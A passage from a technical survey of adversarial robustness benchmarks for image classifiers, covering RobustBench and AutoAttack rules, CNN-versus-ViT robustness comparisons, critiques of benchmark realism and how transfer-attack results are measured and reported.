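| Dataset | Images attacked | ℓ∞ budget | ℓ2 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | All 10,000 test images | 8/255 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | All 10,000 test images | 8/255 | 0.5 (no models listed) |
| ImageNet-1k | 5,000 fixed validation images | 4/255 | None |

It also has lists for common corruptions such as those in ImageNet-C.

The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ lists for CIFAR-10 use budgets of very different strength. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR image, changes each number by only 2.3/255. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) has a WideResNet-70-16, a ResNet with extra filters in each layer, on both lists. The ℓ2 version keeps 84.97% accuracy under attack, and the ℓ∞ version keeps 70.69%.

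The organisers run AutoAttack themselves and ask for a public paper and the trained model. They mark models that used extra training data. If another researcher finds a stronger attack on a listed model, they publish the lower score too. Randomness in the attack hardly affects the score. When Croce and colleagues repeated the test with four random seeds, the standard deviation was below 0.02 points. One run on a WideResNet-28-10 took 11.8 hours on a single GPU.

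Testing every model on the same images makes small differences easier to judge. The Swin-B of Mo and colleagues scores 38.30% on RobustBench's 5,000 ImageNet images, which is 0.16 points, or eight images, above the older record. By their own figure, the lead was 0.47 points.

Preprocessing is less uniform. On ImageNet, each team chooses how to resize and crop the images, and Croce and colleagues treat this choice as part of the model's design. The ℓ∞ budget stays at 4/255 at every resolution, so a model that takes 384×384 images gives the attacker almost three times as many pixel values to change as one that takes 224×224 images.

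Small preprocessing choices can change a ranking. Until May 2022, the RobustBench organisers enlarged and cropped ImageNet-C images that were already 224×224. Correcting this swapped the top two places on the ImageNet corruption leaderboard.

### Which defences RobustBench excludes

RobustBench doesn't accept three kinds of defence, because standard attacks often fail on them even when the models are easy to fool.

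- **Zero gradients.** Some models round their inputs to a few coarse values, so a tiny change to the picture usually has no effect on the scores. The gradient is then zero, and APGD and FAB can't use it. An attacker can approximate the rounding step with a smooth function, but the best approximation differs from one defence to the next.
- **Randomness.** A randomised model may label the same picture correctly once and wrongly the next time, so even the definition of robust accuracy changes. Attackers usually average the gradient over many runs, but this isn't always enough.
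- **Optimisation at test time.** Some defences solve an optimisation problem for each picture before they classify it. Computing a gradient through that process is very expensive or impossible, and attackers usually have to design a special loss.

The second rule excludes most diffusion-based purification, which adds random noise to each image before cleaning it. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the rules could discourage research on such defences, but argue that a reliable test of fewer models is better than a list that greatly overrates some. They plan to relax the rules if a reliable standard test appears. A high rank on RobustBench therefore means a model is among the best of the accepted kinds, mostly adversarially trained networks.

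### The leading models and where ViTs stand

Croce and colleagues also maintain the Model Zoo, a collection of RobustBench models that anyone can download. Its latest available tables include no models newer than 2024. In August 2025, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed the project's last code change as March 31, 2025. More recent papers may therefore report higher scores.

The table shows the best model on each ℓ∞ list and the best model of the other type.

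| Dataset | Place | Model | Type | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | WideResNet-94-16 | CNN | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43 | XCiT-L12 | ViT variant | 91.73% | 57.58% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | WideResNet-70-16 | CNN | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9 | XCiT-L12 | ViT variant | 70.76% | 35.08% |
| ImageNet-1k | 1 | Swin-L | ViT variant | 78.62% | 59.68% |
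| ImageNet-1k | 5 | ConvNeXt-L | CNN | 78.02% | 58.48% |

Ordinary training gives no protection at these budgets. A normally trained WideResNet-28-10 has 94.78% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.00% robust accuracy.

CNNs dominate the CIFAR lists, while ViT variants narrowly lead on ImageNet. The top two ImageNet models are Swin-L networks, at 59.68% and 59.56%, a difference of six images. The best standard ViT, from *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023), ranks 12th with 54.66%. It uses a few convolutional layers in place of the layer that cuts the image into patches. Another ViT-B, trained by Mo and colleagues, scores only 34.40%, so an architecture's name alone is a poor guide to robustness.

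Progress on CIFAR-10 has been slow. In a late-2020 copy of the RobustBench leaderboard, the top model has 65.87% robust accuracy, about eight points below the 2024 record.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) hold that record, reported in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained their network on 500 million samples, with seven synthetic pictures from image generators for every real CIFAR-10 image. The CIFAR-10 training set has only 50,000 images, so the leaderboard now partly measures how well teams can produce and use extra data.

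### Why CIFAR-10 and ImageNet scores are not comparable

The best CIFAR-10 model keeps 73.71% accuracy under attack, and the best ImageNet model keeps 59.68%. The 14-point gap doesn't show which model is harder to attack.

The budgets differ by a factor of two, which can greatly change a model's score. When Croce and Hein attacked a CIFAR-10 model called JEM-0 at both budgets, its accuracy was 6.4% at 8/255 and 42.6% at 4/255.

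The ImageNet budget is smaller for each number, but there are many more numbers. Changing all of them by the full amount gives an ℓ2 length of

$$\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{3{,}072}\approx 1.7 \ \text{ on CIFAR-10} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{4}{255}\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx 6.1 \ \text{ on ImageNet at 224×224.}$$

The ImageNet attacker therefore has half the budget in one norm and 3.5 times as much in the other.

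ImageNet's larger number of classes also lowers its scores. It makes the attack less thorough too, because AutoAttack's nine target classes cover every possible mistake on CIFAR-10 but fewer than 1% of those on ImageNet. The nine targets are the most likely mistakes, so this may not matter much, but any effect would make ImageNet models look more robust than they are.

The gap between two methods can also differ between datasets. On CIFAR-10, a CNN from *Robust Principles* (2023) scores 71.07% and the XCiT-L12 scores 57.58%, a gap of 13.5 points. On ImageNet, the best models from the same two projects score 48.94% and 47.60%, a gap of 1.3 points. The CNN's lead on CIFAR-10 is probably due largely to synthetic training data, since it builds on a method that used up to 50 million generated images.

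### Whether the CIFAR-10 test is realistic

In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021) argue that a budget of 8/255 is unrealistically large and that AutoAttack changes images so much that a simple detector could reject nearly all of them. They also argue that CIFAR-10 results don't carry over to larger images.

They attacked a WideResNet-28-10 with no defence and trained a detector to recognise the altered pictures. The detector converts each picture into its spatial frequencies, where adversarial changes leave a clear pattern, and passes the result to a standard classifier such as a random forest. Lorenz and colleagues then multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of altered pictures that the detector missed:

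| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet at 32×32 | ImageNet at 64×64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 0.0% | 11.0% | 4.3% |
| PGD | 0.0% | 11.7% | 4.3% |
| DeepFool | 53.3% | 53.0% | 48.3% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 42.7% | 48.3% | 46.0% |

DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner look for the smallest change that fools the classifier, so they are hard to detect. AutoAttack begins with APGD-CE, which uses as much of the perturbation budget as it can. On an undefended network, APGD-CE succeeds on nearly every image and leaves few for the other three attacks, which explains why AutoAttack and PGD have nearly the same results in the table. The experiment shows that PGD-style changes are easy to detect, but it doesn't test what AutoAttack adds to PGD.

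The detector also raises many false alarms. Lorenz and colleagues report its F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms. If they tested it on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, its AutoAttack scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 8% of clean images on CIFAR-10, 34% on ImageNet at 32×32 and 39% at 64×64. A detector that rejects a third of clean images would be of little use. The rise in false alarms also explains part of the apparent improvement at the higher resolution.

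A second version of the detector, which uses the classifier's internal features, missed at most 0.33% of AutoAttack's adversarial images on these three datasets and raised few false alarms. But none of the attacks was designed to avoid detection. An attacker who knew about the detector could include it in the attack's loss and search for changes that fool both the classifier and the detector.

The larger problem is that Lorenz and colleagues measured how easily attacks can be detected, not robust accuracy. RobustBench measures whether any change within the budget can fool a model, so a change that does so counts even if it is easy to detect. Croce and colleagues describe robustness to small ℓp changes as necessary but not sufficient, and warn that a good score doesn't guarantee safety in real use. The criticism from Lorenz and colleagues is strongest against people who treat the CIFAR-10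 score as a measure of practical security.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of many image classifiers, repeats these objections and uses FGSM and PGD instead. It also avoids AutoAttack because the attack reduced nearly all models without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy, so their scores barely differed. Scores differ more under the weaker attacks, but a higher score may only mean that a model is harder to attack with FGSM or PGD. Running AutoAttack with a smaller perturbation budget would also separate the scores, without this problem.

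### Attacked images that no longer show their class

Croce and colleagues chose perturbation budgets that are supposed to leave the true label unchanged, but Bartoldson and colleagues found that 8/255 is sometimes too large for this on CIFAR-10. After AutoAttack, a picture of a horse may look like another animal to a person as well as to the network, so a model scored as wrong on it may have labeled the altered picture correctly.

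"Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies" examines the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack fooled the paper's record-setting network. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 labelled the attacked images. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four chose the correct class, or if one person chose it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were not. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the human labellers made the same mistake as the network.

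The team estimated that people would score 90.46% on the whole attacked test set, assuming they would correctly label all 7,371 images that the network got right. This implies that they correctly labelled about 64% of the other 2,629. They scored about 25 points higher on the original versions of those images, but still got roughly one in nine wrong. The attack therefore accounts for about 6.6 points of the 9.5-point shortfall from 100%, and the rest comes from images that were already hard to recognise at 32×32 pixels.

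The human score happens to match a separate prediction. Bartoldson and colleagues trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and fitted the loss with

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and $E$ is the loss that remains however large both become. They also made $B$ and $E$ depend on the quality of the synthetic images. With perfect synthetic data, the formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. They estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times more than their best network needed. A prediction so far beyond the data is very uncertain, and its agreement with three people's labels may be partly luck.

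Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the invalid images from the benchmark, which raises their network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% (7,371 of 9,273). But the reduced set would be unfair to other models. Their network misclassified all 727 removed images, so removing them can only raise its score. Another network might have classified some of them correctly, and AutoAttack would have changed the images differently for that network. Nobody checked the 7,371 correctly classified images, some of which may also be hard for people to recognise.

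The finding matters most at the top of the scale. If people score about 90%, a model that scores 74% is about 16 points below human performance, rather than the 26 points that separate it from a perfect score. Invalid images matter less when comparing two models, unless their scores are only a few points apart.

### Defences that a fixed attack overrates

Defence designers can now test with AutoAttack during development and keep the changes that raise the score. Some of these changes may make AutoAttack fail without making the model more robust, which an adaptive attack can reveal.

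The k-Winners-Take-All model shows how large the error can be. Its designers reported 52.4% robust accuracy, and AutoAttack lowered this to 18.50%. Croce and colleagues noticed that Square Attack had worked better than the gradient-based attacks, a sign that the gradients were misleading. When they reran it with 30 random starts instead of one, robust accuracy fell to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below the gradient-based attacks' result.

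*MeanSparse* (2024) may be a more recent example. It modifies a trained network to make it more robust, but each of the six MeanSparse models in the Model Zoo scores lower than an unmodified model with the same basic architecture on the same list. On CIFAR-10, for example, the MeanSparse version of the WideResNet-94-16 scores 73.10% and the original scores 73.71%. The tables give the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for each model, so AutoAttack probably gave the MeanSparse models higher scores, and a stronger attack then removed the gain.

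Attacks stronger than AutoAttack have made very little difference to the scores of ordinary adversarially trained models. The top three CIFAR-10 models in 2021 scored 66.58%, 65.88% and 64.64% under AutoAttack. Their designers also ran another attack, which lowered the scores by 0.01 to 0.06 points.

The organisers don't require adaptive attacks, mainly because someone has to design each one by hand, which takes a long time, and the result depends on that person's skill. In late 2020, RobustBench's website claimed that researchers could estimate robustness accurately "without adaptive attacks" if they restricted the kinds of models. The later version says "mostly without". A new kind of defence therefore needs its own adaptive test, even if it meets all three rules and AutoAttack gives no warning.

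## Why studies disagree on whether ViTs resist adversarial examples better than CNNs

In 2021, two groups each attacked 1,000 ImageNet images and reached opposite conclusions. Aldahdooh and colleagues concluded that plain and hybrid ViTs are more robust than CNNs. Mahmood and colleagues' strongest attacks fooled every model on every image, so they concluded that ViTs offer no extra security.

*RoBIC* (2021), a paper on measuring robustness, repeats a common observation that no two papers report the same statistics for the same attack, model and images. It attributes this mostly to differences in attack parameters, which papers rarely state. These two studies do state them, so it is possible to trace most of their disagreement.

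| | Aldahdooh and colleagues | Mahmood and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ViTs | ViT-S/16, ViT-B/16, ViT-L/16 and four hybrids | ViT-B/16, and ViT-L/16 at 224×224 and 512×512 |
| CNNs | ResNet50, ResNeXt50, VGG16 | ResNet-50, ResNet-152, two BiT models |
| Pre-training on ImageNet-21k | Plain ViTs only | ViTs and BiT models |
| Images | 1,000 that all ten models classify correctly | 1,000 that the attacked model classifies correctly |
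| ℓ∞ budget for PGD | 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255 | 0.062, about 16/255 |
| PGD steps | Up to 10, each a tenth of the budget | 20, each a twentieth of the budget |
| Carlini–Wagner | ℓ2 version with 10 iterations, ℓ∞ version with 50 | 30 steps, confidence setting of 50 |
| Measures | Attack success rate (ASR), visual quality and frequency content of the attacked images | Robust accuracy |

### What the budget hides

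On ImageNet, Mahmood and colleagues also used the momentum iterative method (MIM) and BPDA. MIM is like PGD, but each step carries over some of the direction of earlier steps. BPDA uses a smooth approximation for any part of a network that has no usable gradient.

| Model | Type | FGSM | BPDA | PGD, MIM, Carlini–Wagner and APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ViT | 23.1% | 7.3% | 0.0% |
| ViT-L/16 (224) | ViT | 27.9% | 8.4% | 0.0% |
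| ViT-L/16 (512) | ViT | 29.8% | 8.4% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 | CNN | 11.8% | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-152 | CNN | 18.1% | 2.7% | 0.0% |
| BiT-M-R50x1 | CNN | 28.7% | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| BiT-M-R152x4 | CNN | 60.9% | 15.2% | 0.0% |

Mahmood and colleagues also write that ViTs have less than 6% robust accuracy under PGD and MIM. The 6% figure comes from CIFAR-10, where a ViT-L/16 kept 5.9% under MIM. On ImageNet, all seven models had zero robust accuracy under both attacks.

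Robust accuracy can't rank models that all score zero. As the attack budget grows, accuracy on the images a model classified correctly before the attack falls from 100% to zero for every undefended network. Networks can differ only at budgets between these extremes, and 16/255 is far beyond that range. Aldahdooh and colleagues' ten models were already at the end of it at a quarter of that budget, misclassifying between 98.4% and 100% of the images under PGD at 4/255. Two CNNs, ResNeXt50 (98.4%) and ResNet50 (98.7%), had the lowest error rates, but ViT-L/16 (98.8%) misclassified only one more image than ResNet50, so the two studies agree at this budget.

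*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) also attributes a disagreement between studies to their different budgets. RobustART, another benchmark from 2021, had found transformers more robust than CNNs, which conflicted with the findings of Mahmood and colleagues. The paper's own benchmark, ARES-Bench, therefore plots each model's accuracy against the budget.

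The number of PGD steps probably matters less. One study uses 10 steps of a tenth of the budget and the other uses 20 steps of a twentieth, so in both, a pixel value that starts from the original image can reach the limit only if every step moves it the same way. Both versions of PGD are therefore fairly conservative, though still strong enough to break nearly everything at 4/255.

### Results that don't match the headlines

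The perturbation budget explains why Mahmood and colleagues saw no difference, but ViTs are not always ahead at small budgets. With PGD at 1/255, Aldahdooh and colleagues found that the smallest plain ViT, ViT-S/16, was the most robust, while the ResNets were about as robust as ViT-L/16 and more robust than ViT-B/16.

Both studies tested a ViT-B/16 and a ResNet-50, and the FGSM results for this pair contradict each study's overall conclusion. Aldahdooh and colleagues concluded that ViTs are more robust, but found the ResNet more robust at a perturbation size of 1/255. Mahmood and colleagues saw no advantage for ViTs, yet in their experiments the ViT kept 23.1% accuracy and the ResNet 11.8%.

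The claim that ViTs are more robust depends partly on how Aldahdooh and colleagues define robustness. They count a model as more robust if an attack has to damage the image more, even if the attack succeeds. For example, the Jacobian saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes a small number of pixels, succeeded on every image for every model. They still called plain ViTs more robust to JSMA because it changed the chosen pixels by more than 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. But it altered less than 1% of the pixels on plain ViTs and more on CNNs. An ℓ0 budget limits the number of changed pixels, so the CNNs did better by that measure.

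Preprocessing makes plain ViTs look worse. Aldahdooh and colleagues passed the PGD images through five kinds of filter, including JPEG compression, before classifying them. With JPEG, the error rate at 4/255 fell to 27.9% for ResNet50 but only to 90.2% for ViT-B/16. Under an adaptive attack, which takes the filters into account, the rates rose to 85.4% and 94.8%. This attack gave the plain ViT a higher error rate than both ResNets in 14 of the 15 combinations of three ViTs and five filters. But the paper's abstract describes plain or hybrid ViTs as more robust than CNNs under adaptive attacks. The results for hybrids support this claim much better. The larger T2T-ViT, for example, had an error rate of 70.1% with JPEG.

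These results also raise doubts about the proposed explanation. Aldahdooh and colleagues suggest that an attacker must spread a perturbation over many spatial frequencies to fool a ViT, while low frequencies are enough for a ResNet. JPEG compression mainly removes high frequencies, so it should do little against a low-frequency perturbation. Yet it restored the correct classification for most of the ResNet50 images and few of the ViT-B/16 images.

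### Pre-training and other differences

Aldahdooh and colleagues compared plain ViTs pre-trained on ImageNet-21k with CNNs trained only on ImageNet-1k, so any robustness advantage for the ViTs could come from the extra data. They accepted the difference in training data because an earlier study had attributed ViT robustness to the architecture rather than pre-training.

Mahmood and colleagues included BiT models, which are CNNs with the same pre-training as the ViTs. Under FGSM, BiT-M-R50x1 scored 28.7%, better than ViT-B/16 and about the same as ViT-L/16 at 224×224, while the ordinary ResNet-50 scored 11.8%. The ViTs' lead over CNNs largely disappears when they are compared with BiT models. Pre-training may not explain the whole gap between the two CNNs, because BiT models also differ from ordinary ResNets in design.

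FGSM results are too erratic to settle the question, though. At the same perturbation budget, BiT-M-R101x3 kept 85.2% accuracy under FGSM on CIFAR-10 but 1.2% on CIFAR-100. PGD reduced its accuracy to zero on both datasets. The 85.2% probably reflects a gradient that pointed FGSM's single step in a poor direction.

Several other differences remain unresolved:

- **Checkpoints.** The two ResNet-50s were not equally good. One had 79.0% clean accuracy and the other 74.5%, so they differed in training, preprocessing or both.
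- **Small budgets.** Mahmood and colleagues did not report ImageNet results at 1/255, where their models might have differed.
- **Carlini–Wagner settings.** A confidence of 50 asks the attack to make the wrong class win by a wide margin. The attack normally has no fixed budget, and the listed settings don't include one, so it is unclear how the ℓ∞ limit of 0.062 was enforced.
- **Black-box attacks.** RayS uses only the labels that a model returns. With 10,000 queries per image, it left ViT-B/16 with 8.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-56 with 0.8%. On ImageNet the order reversed, with 1.6% for ViT-B/16 and 3.1% for ResNet-50.

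### Matching the training

In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021), Bai, Mei and colleagues tried to remove such differences. They objected that earlier studies had compared a ResNet-50, which has about 25 million parameters, with a ViT-B, which has 86 million, so they used a DeiT-S with 22 million instead. They trained the DeiT-S and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1k for 100 epochs each, and the models reached clean accuracies of 76.8% and 76.9%, respectively.

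Under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.001, the DeiT-S kept 22.1% accuracy and the ResNet-50 kept 17.8%. With 50,000 test images, this gap is far too large to be sampling error. But 0.001 is about a quarter of one colour step in an 8-bit image, so saving the attacked picture as a normal file would round the change away. If accuracy falls exponentially with the budget, an attacker needs about 17% more budget to do the same damage to the DeiT-S as to the ResNet-50. At 4/255, both models scored 0.0%.

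Bai and colleagues then used adversarial training, with one PGD step per image and a budget of 4/255.

| Network | Activation function | Clean accuracy | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77% | 32.26% | 26.41% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38% | 40.27% | 35.51% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50% | 40.32% | 35.50% |

An activation function transforms the numbers that pass between a network's layers. ReLU, the usual choice in ResNets, sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its slope jumps at zero. GELU is a smooth alternative that transformers normally use. Switching the ResNet-50 to GELU raised its accuracy under AutoAttack by 9.1 points and erased the DeiT-S's lead, leaving the two models about five images apart out of 50,000.

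The two training recipes still weren't identical. Bai and colleagues trained the ResNet-50 with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and the DeiT-S with AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter. They also trained the DeiT-S on images heavily altered by techniques such as CutMix, which pastes part of one picture onto another.

Neither training recipe worked well for both networks. The ResNet-50's adversarial training collapsed with AdamW and was unstable with heavy augmentation. The DeiT-S's accuracy under 100-step PGD fell from 40.3% to 31.9% with the ResNet recipe. The DeiT-S's own recipe also had to be changed, because full-strength augmentation from the start left the model with about 4% accuracy under five-step PGD. Increasing the strength over the first ten epochs gave about 44%.

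A matched comparison can train both networks with the same recipe or train each with the best recipe available. A shared recipe favours the network it was designed for. If each network gets its own recipe, the result depends on how hard researchers have searched for a good one. Bai and colleagues, for example, found a 9-point gain for the ResNet by changing one component.

They found a similar effect with visible patches on networks without adversarial training. Their attack placed four textured patches on up to 10% of the image. The DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and the ResNet-50 kept 19.7%, but training the ResNet with CutMix raised its accuracy to 49.1%. Adding RandAug, which applies random edits such as rotations and colour changes, raised it to 52.4%. This was the best of eight augmentation combinations for the ResNet, while the DeiT-S had only one. The result therefore shows that augmentation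 can close the gap, but not that the ResNet is better.

### How much the recipe can change

Singh and colleagues compared a ViT-S with a ConvNeXt-T, a modern CNN of similar size, changing the training one step at a time. They trained both models against ℓ∞ perturbations of 4/255. They also tested versions with a convolutional stem, which uses a few convolutional layers instead of cutting the image into patches. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack on RobustBench's 5,000 images, and each row adds one change to the row above.

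| Training | ViT-S | ConvNeXt-T | ViT-S with stem | ConvNeXt-T with stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, basic augmentation, 50 epochs | 31.8% | 37.1% | 34.4% | 37.6% |
| Start from a normally trained model | 39.1% | 41.6% | 44.3% | 42.2% |
| Heavy augmentation | 39.2% | 46.5% | 44.0% | 47.5% |
| 300 epochs instead of 50 | 44.0% | 48.6% | 48.1% | 49.5% |

The ViT gained 16.3 points from the weakest setting to the strongest, and the ConvNeXt gained 12.4. When both models have the same type of stem, the largest gap between them in any row is 7.3 points. A study that used convolutional stems and stopped at the second row would have found the ViT ahead by 2.1 points, but one more change to the training put the ConvNeXt ahead by 3.5.

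Differences in training also make results vary between papers. A DeiT-S is essentially a ViT-S with a different training recipe, yet Bai and colleagues measured 35.50% accuracy for their DeiT-S, 8.5 points less than the final ViT-S without a stem under the same attack and budget. The sets of test images differ, but the sampling error on 5,000 images is only about 1.4 points, much smaller than the gap.

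Which architecture is more robust also depends on the attack's norm. Singh and colleagues tested the same networks with ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, which they had not used in training. With stems and 300 epochs, the ViT scored 50.4% under ℓ2 and 26.7% under ℓ1, slightly ahead of the ConvNeXt's 48.4% and 24.5%, although the ConvNeXt was slightly better against the attack used in training. The table has one result per setting and no measure of variation between training runs, so retraining could change these small leads.

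The convolutional stem also blurs the comparison between ViTs and CNNs, because a ViT with this stem is partly a CNN. Adding it improved the final ViT-S by 4.1 points under ℓ∞ and 12.9 under ℓ2. An earlier study that Aldahdooh and colleagues cite had found that adding convolutional blocks made ViTs less robust. Adversarial training may explain the difference, since Singh and colleagues used it for all their networks.

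### Larger models and more pre-training

Liu and colleagues found that adversarial training works much better on transformers than on CNNs. A Swin model performed best, with more than 60% robust accuracy at 4/255. They attribute this to its use of self-attention while processing the image at several scales, which may help it focus on global features.

ViTs' advantage is small when the CNN is strong. On RobustBench's ImageNet list, the best Swin-L is 1.2 points ahead of the best ConvNeXt-L. ConvNeXt borrows some of its design from Swin, so the two are more alike than one would expect of a CNN and a ViT.

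CNNs can also resist adversarial examples better than ViTs on small images. On CIFAR-10, Mahmood and colleagues tried friendly adversarial training, which stops each training attack soon after it succeeds, allowing at most τ more steps.

| Model | APGD, τ = 1 | APGD, τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 13.7% | 33.7% |
| ViT-L/16 | 19.6% | 33.6% |
| ResNet-164 | 34.4% | 44.5% |

They describe the ViTs and ResNets as similarly robust, but the ResNet-164 leads by at least 10.8 points at both settings. Enlarging the images for the ViTs, which helps the attacker, may account for part of the gap.

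Large-scale pre-training doesn't protect a network by itself. The ViTs and BiT models that Mahmood and colleagues attacked were all pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, and they scored zero under APGD. Pre-training can still be a useful starting point for adversarial training. Liu and colleagues found that models with more pre-training data trained faster than models with random starting weights. Singh and colleagues gained 7.3 points for the plain ViT-S by starting from a model trained normally on ImageNet-1k, but starting from ImageNet-21k weights didn't help further.

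Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, looked for a defence that needs no adversarial training. They compared a ViT-Base's internal activations for 500 pairs of clean and attacked images. The class tokens for the two images in a pair were nearly the same in the first three layers, drifted apart in the middle ones and differed sharply in the last three. Their defence, NeuroShield-ViT, finds neurons that matter for attacked images but not for clean ones, and multiplies their activations by a small number such as 0.1.

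One study reports 77.8% accuracy on adversarial examples without fine-tuning, well above the best ImageNet scores on RobustBench. The figures aren't comparable, because the study's main tests use FGSM, PGD and an attack on the class token instead of AutoAttack, which RobustBench uses. The study also uses only 200 images per dataset, which gives a margin of error of about ±5.8 points. Its models are all ViTs and DeiTs, so the results don't show whether small changes grow through the layers of a CNN in the same way.

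## Test sets for attacks that transfer between models

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes adversarial images on a surrogate model and tries them on a target model they can't inspect. This can work because models trained on the same data often share weaknesses. Researchers simulate the attack with public models by computing the images once on a surrogate, then counting how many each of several other models misclassifies.

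### Why ViTs became standard targets

Early studies measured transfer from one CNN to another. Mahmood and colleagues added ViTs in 2021 and found much lower success rates between the two families. For each pair of models, they ran FGSM, PGD and MIM on the surrogate and kept the highest of the three rates. These are some of their ImageNet results, with an ℓ∞ budget of about 16/255:

| Surrogate | Target: ResNet-152 | Target: ViT-B/16 | Target: ViT-L/16 (224) | Target: ViT-L/16 (512) |
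|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.7% | 23.8% | 18.8% | 24.7% |
| BiT-M-R50x1 | 18.7% | 9.8% | 8.4% | 11.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 40.1% | – | 89.1% | 39.6% |

Adversarial images computed on ResNet-50 fool another ResNet nearly 90% of the time, but they fool a ViT only about 20–25% of the time. Success on a second CNN is therefore weak evidence that an attack works on unfamiliar models, so ViTs are a useful, harder test.

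Transfer depends on more than the type of network. BiT models and ResNet-152 are both CNNs, but adversarial images computed on one BiT model rarely fooled ResNet-152. Images computed on ViT-B/16 transferred well to ViT-L/16 at the same resolution, but no better to the 512×512 version of ViT-L/16 than to ResNet-152.

A low transfer rate between two models can offer some defence, but not against an attacker who has both. For example, a system could pick at random between the 512×512 ViT-L/16 and a large BiT model for each image. MIM images computed on the ViT always fool the ViT but fool the BiT model at most 26.3% of the time, so they would fool this system at most about 63% of the time. However, Mahmood and colleagues also designed an attack that combines the gradients of both models, and it succeeded 91.8% of the time on ImageNet.

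### The 1,000 images from NIPS 2017

Many transfer papers use an "ImageNet-compatible" set of 1,000 images. According to Google Brain's *NIPS 2017*, these are the development images for a competition that the group organised at the 2017 NIPS machine learning conference (now NeurIPS). One team's code, *pytorch nips2017 adversarial*, lists the competition's three contests: untargeted attacks, targeted attacks and defences. The repository *targeted adversarial training*, which appears to contain a copy of the competition toolkit, recommends the images for both developing and testing attacks and defences.

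*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes the images as 299×299 pixels, each with a true label and a target label for targeted attacks. Because the target labels are fixed, every team aims for the same mistakes, and no team can make its attack look stronger by choosing targets that resemble the true classes. The paper doesn't mention the competition and instead cites the 2012 paper that introduced AlexNet, so readers who follow the citation won't find these images.

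Inception v3, a popular CNN at the time, takes 299×299 images. Papers now usually shrink the images to 224×224, which reduces the number of values an attacker can change from 268,203 to 150,528. Shrinking an image after computing the perturbation can weaken the attack.

In *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) measured how resizing and cropping affect accuracy on transferred attacks. They attacked a ResNet-50 with the basic iterative method (BIM), which transfer papers call I-FGSM, and tested the images on nine other models. Average accuracy was 87.79% when each model resized and cropped the images in its usual way, and 86.16% without these steps.

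The 1,000 competition images are probably easier to classify than ImageNet's validation images. Mahmood and colleagues' ViTs misclassified 15% to 20% of the validation set before any attack. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a ViT misclassified 7.5% of the competition images even after a BIM attack computed on a ResNet-50.

Teams that choose an attack's settings on the same 1,000 images they use for the final test also get slightly optimistic results. Li and colleagues avoided this by tuning on 500 separate images.

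### One attack, three percentages

Suppose a model classifies 800 of 1,000 images correctly, and an attack makes it misclassify 400 of those. The 200 images that it already misclassified stay wrong. A paper could report any of these figures:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate (ASR) on correctly classified images | 400 / 800 | 50% |
| ASR counting every misclassified image | 600 / 1,000 | 60% |
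| Robust accuracy | 400 / 1,000 | 40% |

If $a$ is clean accuracy and $s$ is the success rate on correctly classified images, then

$$\text{ASR over all images} = 1-a(1-s), \qquad \text{robust accuracy} = a(1-s).$$

Computing ASR over all images makes inaccurate models look vulnerable. In this example, an attack that does nothing would have an ASR of 20%, even though $s=0$.

The papers use different rules:

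| Study | Images attacked | Reported figure |
|---|---|---|
| Mahmood and colleagues | 1,000 that both models in a pair classify correctly | Share that the target misclassifies |
| Naseer and colleagues | 5,000 that a ResNet50 and a ViT-S classify correctly | Share whose predicted label changes |
| Li and colleagues | 5,000 that all target models classify correctly | Target model's accuracy |
| Wang and colleagues | The 1,000 competition images | Share that the target misclassifies |
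| Fenaux and colleagues | All CIFAR-10 test images, or RobustBench's 5,000 ImageNet images | Share that the target misclassifies, with and without an attack |

Mahmood and colleagues' rule excludes images that were misclassified before the attack, but each pair of models has its own 1,000 images, so two results in their table may be based on different images. Li and colleagues use the same images for every target. They report accuracy rather than attack success rate because a fair success rate would require any model added later to classify all the original images correctly.

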